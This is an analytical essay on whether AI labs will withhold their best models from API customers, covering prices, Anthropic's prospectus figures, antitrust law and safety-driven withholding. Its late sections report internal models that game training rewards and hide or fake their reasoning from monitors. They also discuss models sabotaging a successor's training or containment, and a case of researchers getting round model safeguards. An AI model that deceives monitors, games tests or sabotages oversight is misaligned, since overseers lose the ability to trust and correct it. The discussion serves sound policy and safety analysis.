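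Canva's problem would exist even if Anthropic never withheld anything. Fable's safeguards do not cover design, so Canva can use the same abilities that Claude Design uses. But it has to pay a price that includes Anthropic's margin, and the standard terms give it no lasting right to any model. (A company of Canva's size may have negotiated something better.)

Cursor and Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, have started to train their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information expected more developers to do the same. Cursor took the cheaper route of starting from an open-weight model for Composer 2.5.

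A model of this kind doesn't have to match Fable to be useful. A company that sells a programming tool could use its own model for the many small requests, such as completing a line or renaming a variable, and still buy Fable or Astra for the hard ones. This would save money even if the company didn't fear losing access, so the decision to train a model is only partial evidence of that fear. Having its own model would still reduce the harm if a lab withheld access, because the company could keep its product running even though it would lose its best option for difficult work.

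After Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which competes with Spellbook's contract-review software, Spellbook moved spending to OpenAI. Anthropic had not cut off Spellbook's access to its models or raised the prices it charged Spellbook.

Switching to OpenAI protects Spellbook only while OpenAI is the less threatening competitor. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Work, which produces documents, and promoted GPT-6.2 Astra partly on the model's results in legal assignments. Sam Altman's promise in July not to build every specialized application is some reassurance, but Spellbook can't enforce it.

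Spellbook's move is a warning to Anthropic that withholding its best model could cost it revenue. A customer that shifts its spending because Anthropic launched a rival product would surely also do so if Anthropic refused to sell it the best model. But once the customers who compete with Anthropic have left, or have moved most of their work to their own models, Anthropic has less API revenue to lose by turning them away. Customers who protect themselves against withholding could therefore let a lab withhold and lose less revenue, although they would also leave it with fewer competitors to harm.

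### Price cuts after July

Kantrowitz expected competition to make even the best models less valuable to sell. The main price changes after July partly bear him out.

| Date | What became cheaper | Earlier price per million tokens | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Repeated text on Fable | Not comparable | 75% lower |
| 22 September | OpenAI's Sol models | $4 input, $20 output (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $2 input, $10 output (GPT-6 Sol) |
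| 9 November | Fable | $10 input, $50 output | $8 input, $40 output |
| 17 November | Astra | $10 input, $50 output | $8 input, $40 output |
| 17 November | Repeated text on Astra | $1 | $0.40 |

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI charged the same rates for their best models. When Anthropic then cut its rates, OpenAI cut its own to the same level eight days later. Sellers behave this way when customers can easily compare them and switch.

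The $24 task described at the start, with 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, would have cost $30 on either model in September, so the saving is 20%. Agents save more because most of the text they send is repeated. If 1.8 million of the input tokens are repeats, the bill on Astra falls about 25%, from $13.80 to $10.32, excluding any charge for storing the text.

The cost of a finished piece of work fell much further. According to Newsroom America, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and cost less than a third as much to run. Lower token prices can explain only part of that saving. OpenAI says the newer model also needs fewer output tokens for demanding work, and generating fewer tokens takes less computing. A developer's bill can therefore fall by two thirds without the lab's profit margin falling nearly as much, so the cuts threaten the labs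 less than they appear to.

The labs also charged more for their best models than they had earlier in the year. Fable 5.2 costs 60% more per token than Opus 4.8, which was the best Claude model on general sale until June. Astra costs twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, at the rates OpenAI listed in the autumn. Those rates included a promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference from its original price may be smaller. Prices fell for any given level of ability, but customers continued to pay extra for the newest models.

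The labs' own cheaper models are putting pressure on that premium. On FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. This supports Kantrowitz's view that it is getting harder to charge a high price for the best model, but it also complicates his prediction. If OpenAI refused to sell Astra to companies that compete with Codex, those companies could use Sol and lose almost nothing on this kind of work. To put them at a disadvantage, OpenAI would also have to withhold Sol, the model it recommends for everyday use.

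The labs were discounting their cheaper models to win customers. In August OpenAI was selling two of these models, Luna and Terra, at half its list price on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to the newsletter The Signal. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash in September at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens.

Falling prices reduce what a lab would give up by closing its API, so by Kantrowitz's reasoning, each price cut should make a lab more tempted to withhold its best models. So far, though, both labs have responded to competition by selling them for less. Google seems to expect that it can charge more for one of its cheaper models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose price it plans to double in January 2027, according to Enterprise DNA's *Google gates its new cybersecurity model behind a gov/critical-infrastructure access program*.

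## What ending API sales would cost in revenue and under competition law

Kantrowitz accepted that withholding models would probably eliminate most of a lab's API revenue, but he didn't estimate the amount. Anthropic has since published figures that help to estimate it, in the prospectus it filed for its share sale on 26 October 2026 and in an amendment on 2 November that added its results for July to September.

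### What Anthropic earns, and from whom

| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic attributed the quarter's loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, it made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

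Usage-based fees brought Anthropic $26.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue over those months, and nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

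Anthropic depends less on any single buyer than it used to. In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue, or about $1.1 billion in total, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), which cites Reuters on a draft of the prospectus. Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both compete with Claude Code. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer provided more than 10%, and Sacra reports that customers outside the top five provided 79% of third-quarter revenue.

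### Why consumption revenue is not API revenue

Consumption revenue includes payments from companies that buy Anthropic's own products by the token. If Anthropic closed its API, a startup that builds a legal tool on Claude and a bank that uses the API in software for its own staff would both lose the model, but a manufacturer whose employees use Claude Code on an Enterprise plan would not.

Spending like the manufacturer's can be large. Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 a month per seat, plus usage charges. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month. A company with 1,000 such users could pay Anthropic close to $900,000 a year, most of it probably consumption revenue, without any of its own software calling the API.

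The published figures don't separate these groups. Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion in February, about an eighth of Anthropic's annualized total of $19 billion that quarter, which suggests that outside software provided much of the rest. But Claude Code and Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January, have both grown since then. A reasonable middle guess is that half of consumption revenue comes through other companies' software, but the share could easily be a quarter or three quarters.

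### Revenue at risk

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports consumption revenue of $13.1 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves about $13.2 billion for the third quarter. The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would lose in a quarter of that size under different assumptions, with the loss as a percentage of its total revenue in brackets. The losses include revenue from developers who switch to another lab and the reduction in spending by those who stay but buy a cheaper Claude model.

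| Share of consumption revenue from outside developers | 30% of their spending goes | 60% goes | 90% goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter ($3.3 billion) | $1.0 billion (6%) | $2.0 billion (12%) | $3.0 billion (18%) |
| Half ($6.6 billion) | $2.0 billion (12%) | $4.0 billion (23%) | $5.9 billion (35%) |
| Three quarters ($9.9 billion) | $3.0 billion (18%) | $5.9 billion (35%) | $8.9 billion (53%) |

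If Anthropic withheld only Fable and kept selling new versions of Opus and Sonnet, the loss would probably be nearer the 30% column. It would be closer to the 90% column if Anthropic closed the API or stopped adding new models to it. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so developers would not stay long if the API offered no new ones.

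In the middle case, Anthropic loses $4.0 billion of sales a quarter and saves only a small part of that in costs. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers' tokens at $2.4 billion in the first half, or 15% of revenue. At that rate, Anthropic would save $0.6 billion of computing, or somewhat more if it gives up its most expensive short-term capacity. It would also save the share that cloud companies keep from sales through their marketplaces. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts everything customers pay through those marketplaces as revenue and records the cloud companies' share as an expense. If half of the lost sales went through the marketplaces, the cloud companies would have to keep about 45% of those sales for the lost profit to fall below $2.5 billion, so the middle case would probably wipe out Anthropic's adjusted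 operating profit.

To make up for the loss, Anthropic's own products would have to earn over a third more as a result of competitors lacking its best model. In the middle case, those products brought in about $10.4 billion in the third quarter, made up of $3.8 billion from subscriptions and the other half of consumption revenue. An increase of over a third is conceivable for a company whose total revenue grew 47% in the same quarter, but much of that growth would have happened anyway, and only growth caused by withholding the model counts towards E.

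Falling prices have cost Anthropic much less than ending API sales would. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used so much more. The $600 million doesn't include the November cut in Fable's price. Even so, price competition would have to become several times worse before ending API sales looked cheaper.

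OpenAI has not published comparable figures, and its share sale is now expected next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Business customers provided about 40% of its revenue in June 2026, but that includes companies paying for ChatGPT, so API sales were probably well below 40%. If so, OpenAI would lose a smaller share of its revenue than Anthropic by closing its API, although Altman has argued publicly for keeping it open.

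### Computing bills and shareholders

Anthropic's commitments make lost revenue more dangerous. It has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that before 2031. It owes $69.8 billion in the year from 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of deals Tully counted in the October filing. But many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

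These contracts also weaken the argument that a shortage of chips will lead labs to keep their best models for their own products. When the new capacity arrives, Anthropic will have to pay for most of it whether or not anyone uses it, and API customers would help fill it.

Anthropic could survive a bad year, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its new shareholders would also have little power to object. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a trust with no financial interest in the company will elect most of the board, and that the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' returns. According to Sacra's summary, the prospectus also warns that stronger safeguards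 can limit deployments or delay releases. That would help Anthropic defend withholding a model because it is dangerous, but it would be a poor defence if the aim were to beat Cursor.

### US law on refusing to sell to competitors

A US company can usually choose its customers. The main exception is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means. A developer suing a lab under Section 2 would have to show that the lab had monopoly power or was dangerously close to gaining it. That would be difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models of similar quality and anyone can download Kimi K3.

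If the developer got past that, its best precedent would be *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It then offered Highlands a smaller share of the revenue, and ended the ticket when Highlands refused. Highlands tried to put together its own package, but Aspen Skiing wouldn't sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20% to 11%. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing, which had turned down profitable sales to weaken a smaller rival without a convincing business reason.

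In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court made such cases much harder to win. Telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and the plaintiff accused it of serving them badly. The Court found no antitrust violation and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never chosen to sell this access, so its reluctance didn't show that it was giving up profit to harm competitors. The Court also thought forced sharing would discourage companies from investing, and that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms.

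A federal appeals court applied these rules to software in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013). Novell then owned the word processor WordPerfect, and Microsoft had let it use some programming interfaces in a test version of Windows 95. Microsoft later withdrew them, which helped its own Office programs. Novell argued that Microsoft had sacrificed sales of Windows, but the court looked at Microsoft's overall profits and found no sign that the company had expected to lose money.

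If withholding a model is profitable from the start, because E is greater than L, it looks like an ordinary attempt to make money, and a developer who sued would probably lose. The legal risk is higher if the lab accepts losses now to weaken competitors and earn more later. Anthropic's figures suggest that withholding Fable would lose money at first.

### How EU law differs

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Dominance is easier to prove than monopoly power is in the United States, since European courts normally presume it at a market share of 50% and have found it at around 40%. A developer doesn't have to show that the lab gave up profit.

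The closest European precedent is *Commercial Solvents* (1974). Commercial Solvents supplied a chemical to Zoja, an Italian firm that used it to make a tuberculosis drug, but stopped after deciding to make the drug itself. The Court of Justice ruled that a dominant supplier can't cut off an existing customer just because it has started competing with that customer.

European courts are more cautious about giving a company access it never had. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court said the newspaper would have to show that the network was indispensable, that refusing access was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and that the publisher had no objective justification for refusing.

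In February 2025 the Court limited the reach of *Bronner* in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for car screens. Google had refused to make the system work with an app for finding charging stations. The Court held that access doesn't have to be indispensable when a dominant company built its platform for other companies to use. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. A lab's API is built for other companies to use, but a lab could argue that a model it has run only in its own products was never part of that platform.

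### New models and existing customers

US and European law give a lab more freedom to withhold a new model than to stop selling an existing one. Under *Trinko*, a US developer would struggle to claim access to a model that nobody outside the lab had ever bought. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, partly over its policy of refusing API access to competing apps. In June 2021 a judge ruled that such a general policy was lawful. In Europe, a lab would rely on *Bronner*, and developers would find it hard to show that its model was indispensable while other labs sold good substitutes.

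Withdrawing a model from existing buyers is closer to the conduct in *Aspen Skiing* and *Commercial Solvents*. The judge in the FTC's Facebook case said that cutting off particular competitors might have broken the law, although this had happened too long ago for the FTC to win an injunction. A lab would have a better defence if it cited a chip shortage, distillation or the risk of cyberattacks, and could show that it treated its own products consistently with that reason. It would also have contracts to honour. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, some of it from customers who had committed to minimum spending over several years in return for lower token prices.

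But the difference between the two cases shrinks over time, because labs retire old models. Suppose Anthropic kept selling Fable 5.2, never sold its successors, and retired Fable 5.2 in 2028. Developers would still lose access, just more slowly than if Anthropic had cut them off. They could argue that Anthropic had been selling them its newest model for years, whichever model that was. Anthropic would reply that they had bought each model separately. Neither *Aspen Skiing* nor *Trinko* settles this question.

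A lab that refused to supply only its competitors would lose less revenue than one that ended API sales entirely, since banks and hospitals could still buy the model. But it would take a bigger legal risk, because selling to everyone else would show that it could supply competitors too, and would make it less believable that it refused them because of safety or scarce chips.

Labs also can't make withholding safer by agreeing to do it together. In the worked example, withholding was profitable partly because other labs withheld too. Each lab may decide this on its own, but an agreement between labs not to supply developers could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if none of them has a monopoly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers similar agreements.

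### Investigations and proposed rules

Regulators have so far looked more closely at companies that fund the labs or distribute AI assistants than at the labs themselves. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Meta for barring rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban. The WhatsApp dispute is the closest parallel to a lab withholding its API, though WhatsApp has a much stronger position in messaging than any lab has in models.

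Anthropic faced an open FTC inquiry as it prepared to sell shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). The FTC also enforces consumer-protection law, so the inquiry does not necessarily point to a case about access to models.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, proposed new rules in May in a commentary for the Brookings Institution. Asad Ramzanali works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, and Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing down or blocking competing services. They want similar rules for AI models. Labs would not be allowed to:

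- discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality of service
- cut off a customer because it competes with them in another market
- slow down competitors while giving their own applications faster service
- use customers' data to build copies of their products

These rules would apply without proof of a monopoly in each case, removing the biggest obstacle to a lawsuit. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare the labs to railroads and telephone companies, which the law has long required to serve customers on equal terms. They say Congress or the states could pass such rules, but they don't name a bill. They add that Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans this kind of favouritism by the large platforms it covers, although the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

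Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Their main example is Windsurf, but Anthropic cut it off because OpenAI was expected to buy it, and restored access after the deal collapsed. They also cite the investment firm Menlo Ventures for the claim that payments for access to models exceeded $37 billion in 2025. That figure probably covers business spending on generative AI more broadly, since Anthropic's entire revenue that year was $4.6 billion. The comparison with railroads is also imperfect, because a nineteenth-century farmer often had only one line to ship on, while Spellbook could move its spending to OpenAI. The rules would matter most if every leading lab withheld its best model and developers had nowhere else to go.

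A more serious objection is that the rules would either fail to stop labs from withholding models or force them to sell dangerous ones. If the rules covered only models already on sale, a lab could comply by never selling its best one. If they required a lab to sell any model it uses in its own products, Anthropic could not have put Mythos 5 into Claude Security in August without also offering the model to competing developers. Anthropic might instead have left defenders without the tool. The word "unjust" could allow a safety exception, but a regulator would then have to decide whether a lab that cited cyberattacks was really worried about them or protecting a product.

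## November and December 2026: the case for keeping models inside the labs

By late November 2026 some of the labs' employees wanted to withhold models because they thought the models were dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. People at both labs were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

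Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, so the debates are almost certainly real. But employees who are worried about safety are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, which makes the article a poor guide to how many of their colleagues agree.

They worried mostly about controlling the models. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Labs have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but sources told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

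OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Neither disputed that there was a large gap between internal and released models.

Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which in this debate means releasing the models. Kantrowitz's July essay assumes the opposite, that a lab would withhold its best model because doing so would be more profitable.

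### Products as a safety measure

One option Mills describes is for labs to keep their best models inside the company and let outsiders use them only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. This is the product-only access that Kantrowitz predicted, here justified by safety. Whatever the reason, application developers still couldn't build on the models.

Product-only access does little to stop misuse, but it makes more sense if the lab is worried about what the model itself might do. In its own product, a lab decides which tools the model can use and can record every step the model takes. When an API customer connects the model to its own systems, the lab sees the requests and answers but not what the customer's software does with them.

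How much this helps depends on the product. A mathematics service could return only computer-checked proofs, leaving the model little room to cause harm. But an office agent needs access to a company's email and files whether Anthropic or a competitor builds it.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Some of the best public evidence of a gap comes from mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and an unreleased research version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

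These results show that the labs had extraordinarily capable models that customers could not buy, but not how much of the success came from the model rather than the mathematician or the computing power. To find out, someone would have to give Fable 5.2 the same problem with the same help and computing budget.

Computing power may explain less of the labs' advantage than it seems to. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, around ten times what a subscriber could get from a $200 monthly plan in that time. But at Fable 5.2's price for output tokens, a developer would pay about $1,240 for 31 million tokens through the API. Many companies could afford that, so for a run of this size, they mainly lacked access to the model.

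A lead in mathematics may also add little to the products Kantrowitz had in mind. A model that can prove a famous theorem might be no better than Fable 5.2 at preparing accounts or reviewing contracts, especially if the lab hasn't yet trained it for that work.

*Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) cites an estimate from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's internal models were about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones. The same newsletter reports that an outsider found a score of 186.3 for an internal Claude model, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. This 4% difference doesn't measure how much better the internal model is at any particular job.

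A lead of 1.7 months could just be the usual wait before a launch. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. The two measures aren't quite the same, but comparing them gives no evidence that customers now wait longer than they used to.

The estimate can still agree with Mills's sources if models are improving very quickly. On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed limits on AI development based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI released its record of this loss, measured on its own code.

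METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, a lead of 1.7 months would equal about a year of progress at the earlier pace.

This is only a rough illustration, because it applies OpenAI's rate of progress to Anthropic's lead. METR's result is also about how quickly OpenAI's models improved, not how far OpenAI's best model was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of ability, too. When Anthropic published its own curve in response, it warned that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

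### Why Patel expects the gap to grow

On 2 December, Patel (2026) argued in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the leading labs might stop releasing anything close to their best models. Instead, they would use those models internally for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a more capable one.

His argument begins with the pace of progress. If a lab keeps releasing its models two months late while its progress doubles in speed, customers fall twice as far behind. This may already be happening. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

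Patel also expects the delay to get longer, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that internal research doesn't require. The lab has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure deployment with cloud companies, and deal with legal and public relations questions. It also has to train the model for tasks such as designing slides. This work uses people and computing power that could go into building the next model.

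Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI is probably a year or two away from automating some white-collar jobs completely. If each new model threatened another group of workers, labs might fear a public or government backlash, which they could avoid by using the model privately.

Meanwhile, Patel expects the benefits of release to shrink. A lab could earn far more in the long run by being the first to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, than by selling a little more use of its current models. He cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, in a passage that *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes in full. The fund estimated that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. It also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing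 power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

Anthropic's accounts fit the second estimate. In the first half of the year, serving customers cost it $2.4 billion, about 27% of the $9.0 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure. But Anthropic was selling its best models to developers for some of that time, so a lab can use most of its computing power for research and still sell its best models.

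A lab that stopped serving customers would also need another way to pay for its research. At the end of September, Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit came to about 2.1 times what it owes under its purchase contracts and leases over the following year. At that rate, it could cover those bills for just over two years without any sales, and for longer if it kept selling older models. Two years might be enough if superintelligence were very close, but stopping sales would be ruinous if superintelligence took five years to arrive.

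Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers some support for Patel's view of the labs' priorities. He reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Because a prospectus has to list whatever could hurt the business, the warning may be stronger than Anthropic's managers would otherwise make it. Still, a company that believes this has a reason to put research ahead of sales when the two conflict.

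### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also worried about the speed of AI research. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that the industry should slow down. On 30 November, he set out principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and limits on the pace of development.

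He also proposed that after training a significantly more capable model, a lab should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. The aim is to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

Anthropic adopted a shorter, 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Amodei said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed Amodei's calls for guardrails.

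The mathematician Olle Häggström was scornful of the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Forecasters expect the waiting periods to have a modest effect:

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
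|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The first two columns of estimates come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Lifland works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used that group's model of AI progress, so their results are not an independent check on Lifland's. The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and thinks the six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

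Amodei's proposal would make a lab wait before using a new model for research, but it wouldn't restrict the model's sale. During the wait, the lab could sell the model through its API, run it only in its own products, or leave it idle. It would have slightly more reason to sell, since it couldn't yet use the model to develop the next one, but it wouldn't have to.

### Patel's amendment

Patel wants to add that obligation. Under his version, a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so under this rule it would have had to wait until 7 February 2027 to use the model to build the next one. The amendment would reverse the current order, in which a lab's researchers usually get a model before its customers do.

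The rule would let labs delay a model's release after training, and Patel wants them to take the time to test it and build safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. The public version could also have more safeguards than the internal one. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research if Fable had already been on sale for long enough.

Patel thinks this would give labs more practice at making models safe, show the public and governments what AI can do, and prevent one company from gaining too much power. It would also remove some of the advantage of racing ahead in secret. He means it as a rule for the whole industry, since a lab that adopted it alone would fall behind.

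The amendment might do little for application developers. Patel asks for a model to be "publicly deployed to users", and a lab could argue that putting the model in ChatGPT or the Claude app meets this requirement. The lab could then start using the model for research after 90 days without ever selling it to a competitor. The rule would prevent secret internal use of the best models but still allow the product-only access that Kantrowitz predicted. To prevent that, a law would also have to require API access on fair terms, as Ramzanali and Wheeler proposed in May.

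### Whether public release is too dangerous

One objection to the amendment is that some models may be too dangerous to release. A user might keep trying different prompts until the model helped make a biological weapon. Patel replies that a lab with such weak safeguards should not use the model to build a more powerful one. He compares keeping the model for internal use to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby.

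Patel reasons that a model working on its successor could do much more damage. It could corrupt the successor's training data or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it. If a lab's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a weapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch this kind of sabotage either. He concludes that the problems a lab must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build another.

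This argument is convincing for models that deceive their developers, which many of Mills's sources feared. If a model hides its reasoning from monitors, keeping it inside the lab does not solve the problem.

It is less convincing about misuse. If a model did exactly what its user asked, a lab's own researchers could safely use it to help build the next one, provided they were careful about what they asked for. Selling the same model without safeguards would be reckless, because some customers would ask for weapons. Preventing misuse is therefore partly a separate problem from preventing sabotage by the model, and a lab might solve sabotage first. In June, Amazon's researchers got round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which suggests that misuse is hard to prevent completely.

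Distillation is another difficulty, because a foreign lab outside the rule could start copying a model's abilities on the day of its release, while the American lab that made it waited 90 days to use it for research. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that rivals can't use them to improve their own. That would help, but a rival could still copy the model's other abilities, and the copy might not inherit the refusals. Labs already take this risk whenever they sell a model, but Patel's rule would require them to take it before using their best models for their own research.

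AdamYedidia found Patel's case for public release very convincing overall, but doubted that 90 trouble-free days on the market would be strong evidence that a model was safe to build its successor. Customers asking for contracts or code give a model few opportunities to sabotage another model's training, and a deceptive model might behave well until it had one. Trouble during that period would still be a useful warning.

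### Three motives for withholding

A lab could withhold its best model to help its own products, to prevent harm, or to speed up its research. The motives would lead to different forms of access:

| Motive | Who can use the best model | What the lab gives up | Evidence for the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product advantage | Customers of the lab's own products | API sales, in the hope of selling more products | The lab refuses competitors that pass safety checks, while running the model in its own general products |
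| Safety | Vetted outsiders, users of a narrow product, or only some of the lab's staff | Some or all sales of the newest model | The lab also limits its own use, and widens access when safeguards improve |
| Faster AI research | The lab's own researchers and systems | All sales of the newest model, in the hope of building a better one | Researchers use the model heavily from the start, while customers get older models for longer and longer |

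If Anthropic closed its API, its own products could still use its best model. If it kept that model entirely internal, those products would have to run on older ones. A delay of a few weeks would cost Anthropic little, but a delay of a year could cost it a large part of its business, because most of its revenue comes from recent models. The loss would be smaller if rivals also held back their best models.

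Anthropic's recent behaviour fits the safety motive best. The Straits Times reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. A lab that wanted a model mainly to speed up its research would have little reason to hold it back from its own staff.

The research motive could still become important after the 14-day wait. If Anthropic began using its next model for research after two weeks but didn't sell it for six months, customers would lack access while the company gained an advantage from it. Anthropic could truthfully say it was still working on safeguards for the public, so outsiders would struggle to tell which motive mattered more. They could judge better if they knew when research use began and how many staff were preparing the model for release.

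Product-only access is easy to detect because customers can see that the lab's product uses a model they can't buy, but outsiders may not know that an internal-only model exists. Evaluators inside the labs could help. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants the law to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

Kantrowitz anticipated only the first of these motives, product advantage. A lab could withhold its best model for safety or research even if selling it would earn more in the short run, so those motives don't depend on his argument that selling models will become a poor business. The research motive dates back to at least 2025, when some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to keep their best models for their own research.
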